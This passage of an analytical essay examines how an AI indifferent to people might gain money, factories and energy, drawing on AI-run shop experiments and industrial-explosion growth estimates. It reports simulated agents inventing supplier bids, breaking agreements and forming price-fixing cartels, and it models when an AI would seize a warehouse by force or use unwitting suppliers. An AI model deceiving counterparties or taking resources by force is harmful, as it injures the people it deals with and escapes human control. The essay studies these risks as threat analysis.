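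In real shops, agents have also had to deal with people trying to cheat them. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, it lost money and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better records of item costs, and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses largely disappeared. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many such requests.

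Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded an AI-run machine to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

In the largest test so far, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, $100,000 and a payment card. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) explains that the founders wanted to find out what such an agent can't handle, not to make a retail profit. After about four months Luna had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Four months' rent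 alone comes to $30,000.

Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. A café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, had a better start, but PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers only its first weeks, when curiosity may have brought in many of the customers.

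The experiments support the claim that money buys other people's ability to convert resources, even though these agents are mediocre shopkeepers. Suppliers sold to Claudius, and people went to work for Luna. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office machines where the agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs a fee to restock the shelves. None of the agents needed a factory or hands, but they did need people who were willing to help. One of Luna's employees told the *New York Times* that an AI boss with no humans wouldn't work.

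### Why a profitable agent doesn't prove a motive

The simulations could be read as evidence that AI systems want money. Opus 5 made its record sum while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with its rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, planning to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

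But Andon Labs had told these agents to make as much money as possible, so the vending contest can't show whether they have a general drive for money or were following instructions. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with an unrelated goal would also seek money, because money would help it reach that goal. To test that, you could ask an agent to translate an archive, give it a budget and a bank account, say nothing about profit, and watch whether it tries to raise more money.

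The contest does show how an agent treats other people's interests when they get in the way of its task, which matters for any argument about indifference. But the results vary by model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and earned less than earlier models. In the real shops, the models failed by being too generous instead. Anthropic suspects that training its models to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. A model that lies to a simulated supplier also wouldn't necessarily lie to a real one.

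### Trade or robbery

An agent that can buy what it needs may have no reason to take it. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, two early writers on machine ethics, used this idea to argue that powerful AI would be safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise their arguments. Waser held that cooperation and trade are themselves useful for most goals, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Hall expected powerful AI to behave ethically in order to gain from trade and comparative advantage.

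Economists use comparative advantage to explain why both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can inspect ten bridges or build ten sensors in a day, while a person can inspect one bridge or build a tenth of a sensor. To inspect a bridge, the machine gives up one sensor it could have built, while the person gives up only a tenth of a sensor. If the machine gives the person half a sensor per inspection, both are better off than if they had worked alone.

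This is sound, but it doesn't guarantee the person any minimum pay. The machine will never give more than one sensor for an inspection, and if sensors become cheap enough, one sensor won't buy a day's food.

The comparison also covers only trading and leaving each other alone, but a powerful agent may have other choices. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that rational agents will trade and cooperate only as long as they gain more that way than by force or other means. Which option gains them more depends on the risks and rewards of each.

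Suppose a warehouse is worth $10 million to an AI and the owner will sell for $6 million. Buying it leaves the AI $4 million better off. If it tries to seize the warehouse and succeeds, it gains the full $10 million, but if it fails, it loses $30 million because the authorities freeze its accounts and shut down some of its machines. With a 70 per cent chance of success, seizure has an expected value of

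0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

million dollars, so the AI buys. With a 95 per cent chance, the expected value is $8 million, twice the gain from buying, and it seizes. The change comes at 85 per cent. The warehouse and the asking price are the same throughout, so the owner's safety depends on how well the police and courts work.

Thorstad's example of the bank he wouldn't rob leaves out the risk of arrest, so only his conscience stops him. In real life, most people who want money are also deterred by the police and have jobs that are a better deal than theft. An indifferent agent would have no conscience, but it would still face the police and could still earn money.

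The trade argument depends heavily on how strong the agent is. A weak agent that will need its suppliers next year, and could be arrested for stealing, has good reason to pay its bills. Both reasons weaken if it later builds factories that replace those suppliers and defences that make arrest unlikely. Years of honest dealing would therefore be poor evidence of how the same agent would behave once it no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

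### Displacement by price

An AI could displace people without stealing anything, by offering more for the resources they need. Solar developers, for example, often offer far more for American farmland than crop farmers pay. The average cash rent for cropland was $161 an acre (about $400 a hectare) in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture. When Purdue University polled farmers in 2024, solar lease offers of $1,000 an acre (about $2,500 a hectare) or more were common. An offer of $1,000 is roughly six times the average crop rent.

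The comparison shows that a landowner who wants the highest income will sometimes stop growing food, although food is a more basic need than electricity. It isn't evidence that anyone is going hungry, because solar companies make such offers only for suitable land near a grid connection, and they sell the electricity to people. Sellers respond to what buyers can pay, and a data centre's owner may be able to pay more for a field's sunlight than its neighbours can pay for its grain.

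Rising food prices work against this. Suppose a hectare yields 11 tonnes of maize, close to the American average, and maize sells for $170 a tonne. If other costs stayed the same, the price would have to rise by about $190 a tonne, slightly more than doubling, for the grower to match the solar rent. Scarcity might push the price that high long before solar panels covered the farm belt, and farmers could then outbid the solar companies for the remaining fields.

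This protects poorer people less. In a rich country, most people spend only a small part of their money on grain, and they would pay the higher price. A family that already spends half its income on maize would have to spend all of it to buy the same amount if the price doubled. If the family also earned less because machines had taken over its work, it would have to eat less, and the food it needed but couldn't buy wouldn't raise the price of maize.

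The buyer's wealth matters too. If AI-owned or AI-run businesses could pay $25,000 a hectare instead of $2,500, maize would have to cost about $2,400 a tonne before farmers could compete. Governments can prevent this by protecting farmland, taxing the buyers or giving people money for food. Landowners would gain from the higher rents, though they would also have to pay more for food. The greatest danger is to people who own nothing the new buyers want.

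### Economies that stop depending on human labour

Most people's bidding power comes from their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if AI replaced human labour across the economy. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to take part. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where they have no vote.

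On this account, a firm makes a sensible decision when it replaces its staff with cheaper AI, and it may lose out to competitors if it refuses. Together these decisions reduce workers' share of income. A government that can get its tax revenue from AI companies then has less reason to listen to citizens, while the companies have more money to influence it. In a mild outcome, people still become richer because the economy grows, even though they own a shrinking share of it. In a severe outcome, they can no longer afford what they need.

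The paper's scenario requires machines that can do most paid work, including a lot of physical work that Luna still has to hire people for. It doesn't require molecular nanotechnology, any single AI to seek power, or anyone to break the law.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong that this kind of failure seems unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what they intend. People with loyal and highly capable AI advisers should notice they are losing control, and could tell the advisers to look after their investments and political interests. He was more worried that a small group of people would deliberately use AI to take power.

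Kulveit answered objections of this sort in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complained that people tend to pass the difficulty from one institution to another. When asked what would keep the economy working for people who can't earn a wage, they say the state will redistribute wealth. When asked what would keep the state responsive once it no longer needs those people, they point to culture or advice from future AI. The paper claims that the same change weakens all these institutions together, so we can't safely assume that any of them will rescue the others.

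Greenblatt's condition would help people who have assets to protect. A loyal AI could advise a farmer to hold out for a better solar lease, or help a pensioner buy shares in the company that wants the land. It could do much less for a tenant with no savings whose work nobody will pay for, because good advice doesn't give the tenant money to bid with. That tenant would depend on political decisions about who owns the machines and who receives the income from them.

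## Existing factories: war production and the resale of closed plants

An agent with money can pay other people to convert resources to new uses, but they are still limited by the factories, tools and skills they have. An AI that took control of industry would face the same limits. Two episodes in American history give a rough idea of these limits. In the early 1940s the car industry switched almost entirely to making weapons, and in the 1990s three large aerospace plants sold off their equipment, including even the cafeteria chairs.

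### From cars to tanks and bombers

In 1940 American carmakers employed about 516,000 people and sold 3.7 million vehicles. They made no military equipment before 1939, according to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026). In January 1942 a new government agency, the War Production Board, ordered them to stop making passenger cars once they had met that month's quotas. By July about 95 per cent of the industry was working on defence.

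That figure makes the conversion look easier than it was, because much of the work took place in new buildings. In October 1941, when the companies were still making cars, they planned to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and 38 per cent in converted factories.

People disagreed about how much of the existing car-making capacity was usable. Late in 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using idle capacity to build 500 planes a day. In the speech preserved in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, he complained that new engine factories would produce nothing until the autumn of 1942. A press article among his papers, *Debate; Reuther Plan*, called the figure ridiculous because Detroit lacked some of the necessary tools and skills. According to Wanek, early estimates of the adaptable share of the industry's plants ranged from 15 to 50 per cent, with the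 carmakers' own estimates near the bottom. A congressional committee noted that the companies changed their position only when they could no longer make cars. The low estimates may therefore partly reflect the carmakers' reluctance to give up profitable sales, which an indifferent AI wouldn't share.

Ford made no civilian vehicles from 1942 to 1945, but it built its bombers in a new factory rather than an old car plant. According to A. J. Baime, writing for History.com, it began the project in the spring of 1941 and put up a mile-long factory at Willow Run, Michigan, to make the B-24, a heavy bomber. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, says that Ford started production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. Willow Run didn't become the prime example of mass-produced aircraft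 until 1944 and 1945, about three years after the project began. At its peak it had nearly 50,000 workers, and Ford had built more than 8,600 B-24s by the end of the war, according to Ford's *We Played a Major Role in the "Arsenal of Democracy" During World War II*.

Machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal, held up production across the industry. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just to make aircraft engines. Geschelin's *Conversion for War* (1942) helps explain why. Making a connecting rod, which joins a piston to the crankshaft, took 25 operations for a Cadillac and 93 for an Allison aircraft engine. New tools took six to twelve months to arrive, and design changes then made some of the preparation useless. Wanek reports that 372 changes to the first B-24 design required 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling at Ford.

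The government began building Chrysler's tank factory in September 1940 and finished in April 1941, but the factory wasn't fully operational until early 1942, about a year and a half after construction started. Before making its first model of tank, Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures, which hold a part in position while a machine works on it. American factories made 331 tanks in 1940 and 29,497 in 1943.

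### What carried over

The old car plants were most useful for products similar to cars, such as jeeps and trucks, and for parts that went into tanks and planes elsewhere. Some of their tools were useful only for making cars. A die is a shaped steel block that presses sheet metal into one specific part. The press can take a different die, but a die for a 1941 car bonnet can only make that bonnet. *Time* reported alarm in Detroit at rumours that the War Production Board would have all the car dies scrapped for their steel. The dies' official value was $60 million, but they were worth far more to anyone who wanted to make cars again quickly.

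The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of a conference for trade editors, has many examples from smaller firms. Officials admitted that most existing tools weren't suited to war work, so they had to search idle workshops for machines that together could do a job. Eight makers of gas stoves pooled their equipment to build rudders and tail surfaces for aircraft. Car-body welders needed three to six weeks of training before they could weld stainless steel to the required standard.

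The best example is a firm that made metal handbag frames. It wanted to make a device for loading a rapid-fire gun, but the design called for a casting, which the firm had no machines to mill or grind. The owner redesigned the device in pressed sheet metal, which his machines could handle. The new version weighed half as much and passed its test. The officials were trying to persuade other firms to convert, so they naturally chose successes. But the example shows that the cost of converting a factory depends on the product's design as well as the machines. An AI very good at redesigning parts might convert factories faster than wartime engineers did, though it would still have to wait for new tools and test the results.

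Once production started, plants still took time to become efficient. The Consolidated Vultee plant in San Diego needed 24,800 hours of labour to build a B-24 in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later.

Converting back took time too. Near the end of the war, carmakers warned that the first new cars might not appear until nine months after victory in Europe, as *Time* reported. A government official had predicted three months. The carmakers were asking for priority in getting machine tools, so they had a reason to give a pessimistic estimate.

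### The sale of three aerospace plants

Wartime records show how long conversion took, but not the dollar value of what was lost. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, come closer to measuring conversion yield. They studied three aerospace plants in southern California that closed or scaled back after the Cold War, when military orders collapsed. The plants sold more than 20,000 lots for $18.7 million. Ramey and Shapiro also knew what the owner of one plant had originally paid for 129 of its most valuable lots, and when.

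They wanted to separate the value a machine loses through age from the value it loses because its owner has to sell it. They first adjusted the original price for inflation, which gives *I*, the cost of buying the machine new. They then estimated *K*, its replacement cost after *a* years of ageing:

*K* = *I* × exp(−0.09*a* + 0.0013*a*<sup>2</sup>)

The expected sale price is then roughly

*S* = (1 − *d*) × *K*,

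where *d* is an extra discount for each type of equipment. The full equation also has a small constant and a discount for rebuilt machines. For machine tools *d* was 0.63. A ten-year-old tool that would cost $100,000 new is therefore worth about $46,000 after allowing for age, but the seller gets only about $17,000.

On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of its age-adjusted replacement cost. The estimates for a new item resold immediately differ widely by type:

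| Equipment | Lots in the sample | Cents recovered per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and similar | 6 | 59 |
| Machine tools | 99 | 38 |
| Measuring instruments | 7 | 38 |
| Ovens, computers and other items | 8 | 32 |
| Profilers | 7 | 17 |
| Large structures | 2 | 4 |

Profilers are machines, often 75 feet or longer, that cut large pieces of aircraft wing and fuselage. Few other industries work on pieces that large. The two large structures, which Ramey and Shapiro analysed separately, were expensive to dismantle and reassemble. Some groups are very small, and the margin of error for forklifts runs from about 36 to 82 cents, but even the low end is about twice the figure for profilers.

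About three-quarters of the equipment sold by the three plants, measured by value, went to buyers outside aerospace, including machinery dealers who may have resold some of it to aerospace firms. At the plant with purchase records, aerospace firms paid about 40 per cent more than outsiders for comparable equipment. Outsiders don't pay for capabilities they don't need. For example, one aerospace wind tunnel could produce winds of 270 miles an hour, but most of the customers who rented it from its new owner, such as bicycle helmet designers, needed only low speeds.

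We can't apply the 28 cents directly to other industries. An auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment was unusually easy to sell to other sectors, rating it 10 out of 10, compared with 2 for steel. But the plants were selling during a slump. When airlines sold 391 used aircraft while their industry was growing, there was no significant discount beyond the effect of age, though those planes also stayed in the same use. A low price may therefore mean that a machine is hard to adapt, or that few people want one that year.

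### When a machine is worth more than its price

Sale prices can also understate how useful equipment is to someone who controls the whole plant. An outside buyer will pay less for a machine because of the costs of finding it, moving it and installing it elsewhere. An owner who keeps the plant together avoids those costs and keeps the foundations, cranes, wiring and staff that make the machine productive. An auction price can also be lower than what the machine is worth to the winner, who needs to pay only slightly more than the second-highest bidder is willing to offer.

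Suppose a line of metal presses would cost $10 million to replace but sell for $2.8 million. Its owner wants to make robot frames and can adapt the line for $2 million. If a new line would do the job no better, adapting the old one saves $8 million, nearly three times the resale price, and may also save a year of waiting for new equipment. If the owner has no use for pressed metal, the line is worth only what someone else will pay, less the cost of removing it.

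The owners of the closed plants sold equipment, but at the time of the study they hadn't sold any buildings. Ramey and Shapiro explain that owners often demolish old plants because removing asbestos and meeting other environmental standards would cost more than the building is worth. Some of that cost exists only because the rules protect people, so an indifferent AI that staffed the building with robots and could get away with breaking the rules might use the building without paying it. Other buildings are physically unsuitable, as carmakers found when they needed large, reinforced halls for heavy military equipment.

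### Asset specificity in a chip factory and a data centre

Asset specificity is economists' term for how much value an asset loses outside the use, place or business relationship it was made for. A forklift has low specificity because almost any warehouse can use it. A profiler has high specificity, and a die for one model of car has even higher specificity. Skills can also be specific, such as a technician's knowledge of one unusual machine.

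A modern chip factory's power supply, water treatment and ordinary workshop tools could serve other industries. Another manufacturer that needs very clean air might use the clean rooms after rebuilding them. But the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers are close to useless for anything else, and could not be adjusted to make car doors or batteries. Changing the patterns lets them make a similar chip, though switching from memory chips to processors might require new equipment and months of adjustment.

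A factory built on the site of a data centre could use the building, grid connection, transformers and much of the cooling equipment, but not the processors. Many AI processors are specialised even compared with other computer hardware. They are excellent at multiplying large arrays of numbers, which also helps with some scientific simulations, but they are poorly suited to running an ordinary company database.

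Yet an AI that wanted computing power wouldn't have to convert the data centre. Reprogramming the processors for another suitable calculation takes new software and perhaps a few minutes. Like the steel bridge, the processors are broadly useful as they stand, so an indifferent AI would have more reason to take over a data centre than to dismantle it.

Because factory equipment is specialised, controlling other industries would also be of limited use. An agent that owned every car plant in the world would have presses, robots, electricity and skilled mechanics, but it couldn't use them to replace worn-out processors any time soon. It would need a chip factory's specialised machines, or years to build them. Wartime manufacturers with plenty of factory space similarly had to wait for machine tools.

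### The people who do the converting

Wartime conversion depended on extensive cooperation. By July 1943, more than 22,000 companies were working on the car industry's defence contracts. Carmakers shared patents and trade secrets, and experienced contractors trained new ones. Even so, car production ended only when the government banned it. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, from the same official history, reports that the government paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding and converting industry for aircraft production.

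An AI trying to convert existing factories would need similar help from people as long as machines couldn't do the work themselves. Engineers could refuse to retool a plant, and suppliers could refuse to deliver. With ordinary technology, they would often have months or years to refuse, but fast molecular nanotechnology might leave them no time.

But people can cooperate without knowing what they are helping to make. The War Production Board described one firm that had gone from making children's scooters to making confidential parts for an aircraft instrument company. An AI that placed ordinary orders through ordinary companies might not need to tell its suppliers what the parts were for.

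## New industry: how fast automated factories could multiply

A car plant can't easily make processors, but a complete set of industries can build another. Mines supply ore, smelters turn it into metal, and machine tools cut the metal into parts for new mines, smelters and machine tools. People now do much of this work, and factories can't produce more people. If machines did all of it, the industries could keep copying themselves until they ran out of ore, energy or space.

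An AI that built its industry this way would choose materials much as a mining company does, digging where copper is concentrated and passing over ordinary rock. How much it could build in a decade would depend mainly on the doubling time.

### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a May 2025 note for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how fast automated factories could multiply. They expect physical industry to speed up in three stages.

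In the first stage, AI directs human workers. The workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch what they do and advise them, while other AI systems plan whole factories. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. No single robot would need to copy itself, because a network of factories could make parts for the machines that produce those parts. The third stage is nanotechnology, which Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes as atomically precise manufacturing. The first two stages need only steel, copper, electricity and familiar kinds of machines, though the second needs much better robots.

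Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three rough guesses. Bringing average workers closer to the best ones might double output, running every firm as well as the top firms might triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round down to 10.

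The figure looks high. The three gains may overlap, since top firms are presumably productive partly because they employ good workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more detailed series from 2026, cites American data showing that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the difference in productivity between good and bad plants comes from things AI might supply, such as better management and research. These plants may not match Davidson and Hadshar's "top firms", but a 50 per cent gap is much smaller than a threefold one. A factory also can't make ten cars from the steel for one, however good the advice it gets, so tenfold output would need far more metal and energy.

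### The robot estimate

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year with present physical technology. They say the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They reach the one-year estimate in two ways.

The first estimate compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital (the note misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, factories making only more factories would take about two years to produce their own value. The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh it. They also expect AI management to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, and estimate that it would take a year or less.

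This method treats the new equipment as idle until the doubling is complete. If each new machine started work at once, and none wore out, the stock would grow continuously and double in

ln 2 × 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 1.4 years

instead of two. In practice machines do wear out and new ones take time to install, so the simpler figure isn't obviously too slow.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and ran day and night might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

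But that price assumes a factory that already exists and spreads its cost over about ten years of production. If the factories must also double in a year, each robot's price has to cover roughly ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building a factory in weeks would also be much more expensive than in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning brings it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first.

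They call it a rough research note and say they aren't very confident in its methods or conclusions. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but an appendix concludes that "a few years" is likely.

### What compounding does

The difference between one year and a few years is larger than it sounds. If a stock doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>.

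| Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| 6 months | about 1,000,000 times |
| 1 year | 1,024 times |
| 2 years | 32 times |
| 3 years | 10 times |
| 6 years | 3.2 times |

According to Davidson and Hadshar, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots at the time of writing. A total of 100,000 would grow to about 100 million in ten years if it doubled every year, and to about 320,000 if it doubled every six years.

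### Counting what every industry buys

Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a more careful estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and other official data on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out.

A single invented industry is enough to illustrate the method. Suppose it makes $100 of machinery a year with $80 of equipment. It uses up $50 in materials and electricity and needs $10 to replace worn-out equipment. If it has no wages to pay and nobody takes any of its output for anything else, it has $40 left for expansion. Its growth rate is

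*g* = (100 − 50 − 10) / 80 = 0.5 a year,

which means it doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

The real calculation covers 398 industries that depend on one another. It finds the mix in which every industry grows at the same rate, which is the fastest the whole economy can sustain. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this in the 1930s. Binder assumes machines do all the work but otherwise keeps production methods as they were in 2017. The following results add one complication at a time.

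| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running their present hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Free labour, plants running day and night | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Also harder mining and costlier energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
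| Also a share of output for people to consume | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The American economy takes decades to double, even though industry may be able to copy itself much faster. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) explains that this is because people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. More factories would be of little use because nobody would be available to staff them. In a fast-growing robot economy, machinery would rise from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and metals from less than 1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent.

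The last row of the table matters less for an indifferent agent. In a comment under one of Binder's posts, a reader responded to *The AI Industrial Explosion* by asking who would buy a car every other day. Another reader compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the local animals want the products. An AI that wanted more factories for its own purposes wouldn't need customers either. If people stayed in charge, weak demand might slow growth considerably, unless they were competing for military power.

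Binder's result is not independent of Davidson and Hadshar's, because both use American government data and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest their first method. Data from other rich countries provide a better check. Binder gets doubling times of between 1.0 and 1.8 years for these countries with free labour, leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose figures are unreliable.

All these figures depend on full automation. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for Forethought. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because we can't use a growth rate for an economy without workers to predict when, or whether, anyone will build the machines to replace them.

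### A slow start

The present economy also could not begin doubling every year as soon as the robots were ready, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift in production, using energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build.

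If plants keep their present hours, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years. Running plants day and night cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it to about four. Reusing old equipment saves a few months at most. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

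If every later doubling takes two years, energy output after ten years would be about 13 times its starting level, far short of 1,000. Robots would multiply much faster because there are almost none at the start. In Binder's round-the-clock scenario, there are more than 20 million of them after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The thousandfold figure is therefore plausible for a small new industry that can draw on a large old one, but not for the whole economy in its first decade.

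In Binder's model, people's consumption never falls below today's level. An agent indifferent to people would have no reason of its own to protect that consumption, so its industry might grow somewhat faster at first. On the other hand, machines in the model can do every job from the first day, whereas real automation would probably arrive unevenly.

### Construction time and permits

Delays do more damage to a fast-growing industry than to a slow one, because the equipment tied up in an unfinished factory could have been multiplying elsewhere. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a simple equation. If capital would grow at rate *A* with no delay, and each new piece takes *L* years to come into use, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

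*g* = *A* e<sup>−*gL*</sup>.

With *A* = 0.8 and no delay, the stock doubles in a little over ten months. A two-year delay reduces *g* to about 0.38, and doubling takes 1.8 years. If better machines double *A* to 1.6 but the delay stays the same, *g* rises only to about 0.54, so doubling still takes 1.3 years. Further design improvements help less and less if construction still takes as long.

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Builders install equipment gradually, so a two-year project ties up the average piece for only about a year. In Binder's full model, a one-year delay for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49. Even with the two-year delay, the doubling time is 1.4 years. Long construction times make yearly doubling unlikely,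 but growth would still be much faster than it is today.

Permits are harder to include in the equation. Forethought says the yearly doubling holds "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The 2017 tables come from a regulated country, so they include many of the ordinary costs of compliance. But the much faster growth rates in the third part of Binder's series depend on AI eliminating regulatory waiting time entirely, which is a political assumption rather than an engineering one.

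A limit on the number of sites would slow growth much more than permit delays would. If every permit took two years but builders could apply in advance, the first factories would arrive two years late and later ones could follow at the usual pace. If a government instead allowed only 100 new factories a year, there would be 1,000 after ten years, however quickly they could have multiplied. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but doubts it would stop it, because countries that allowed the robots would become far richer. There is a separate dispute about whether people could enforce limits on factory building against an AI that wanted to expand.

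### Energy payback

A power source can't multiply faster than it generates the energy used to build it. If a solar installation takes *E* years to generate that energy, an economy that runs on such installations can't grow faster than 1/*E* a year, even if nothing else limits its growth.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates an energy payback time of about 1.6 years for large-scale solar power with current technology. This limits growth to 0.64 a year, or a doubling time of about 1.1 years. When he includes the other industries, an all-electric economy takes about 1.4 years to double. Energy payback constrains growth but changes the estimate little. An earlier version of the solar calculation assumed only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

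He then asks how much engineers could shorten the time a solar power system takes to generate the energy used to build it, without using atomically precise manufacturing. Most of the mass in a modern solar panel helps it survive outdoors for decades, which is unnecessary in an industry that doubles every few months. He designs a thin plastic sheet, similar to the film farmers lay over soil, that lasts one year. With batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once the factories that make it and various delays are included, the power supply could double in about 16 days.

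If this is even roughly right, very fast growth in energy supply doesn't require nanotechnology. But the design exists only on paper. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, well short of a year. The estimate covers only energy, and Binder acknowledges that robots and chips have longer supply chains and could limit growth more than energy does.

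Nanotechnology wouldn't escape all these limits either. Chemistry sets a minimum amount of energy for making iron or aluminium from ore, and the best existing plants use only about twice that minimum. A nanotechnological economy would also have to store power overnight and send it long distances, unless it could do all its work locally, in which case Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days.

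### Ore and chips

Ordinary industry needs particular materials, such as copper, and can't use just any matter. Copper ore averaged about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 per cent today, so a mine now has to process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. An economy ten times larger might have to use ore with only 0.15 per cent, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and would then need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper.

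In rock that contains less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary minerals instead of sitting in separate grains that a mill can crush and sort. Extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from those grains. Most of the Earth's crust contains copper in this form, so it isn't practical to mine as copper ore. Molecular nanotechnology might change that, though the extraction would still take energy. An AI with ordinary machines would depend on deposits that geological processes had already concentrated.

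Rising mining costs wouldn't stop growth soon, because mining is only about 1 per cent of American output and could become much more expensive without slowing the whole economy much. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring if the wires are thicker. Oil is scarcer. By the time the economy was four times its present size, it would have used up most of the reserves, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth. It is still unclear whether gold and silver would limit growth. One of Binder's readers estimated that extracting today's supply of them from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, though manufacturers would use less as the price rose.

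Chips may be a more serious bottleneck. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that chip-making might hold growth back, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chip-making requires only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that manufacturers could make up for the long lead times by expanding the industry more. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and might be missing a bottleneck within a larger category.

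I think the reader's argument is stronger. An industry's share of total cost is a poor measure of how much its absence would disrupt production. A robot is useless without a processor, however cheap the processor is, and American arms makers in 1942 had plenty of money and factory space but still waited months for machine tools. The input-output tables treat everything within an industry as interchangeable, so they wouldn't show a shortage of one specialized machine. Another reader suggested a partial solution, using older kinds of chip that can be made without the most advanced printing machines. The resulting computers would use more electricity for the same work, but the robots could still multiply.

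### Tasks that machines can't yet do

Full automation is the largest assumption in all these estimates. The economists Chad Jones and Chris Tonetti, who have studied how automation contributed to past growth, describe production as a chain with weak links. Even when machines do most tasks, the tasks that people still do slowly limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that firms have automated about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, automating half of them would take about 34 years.

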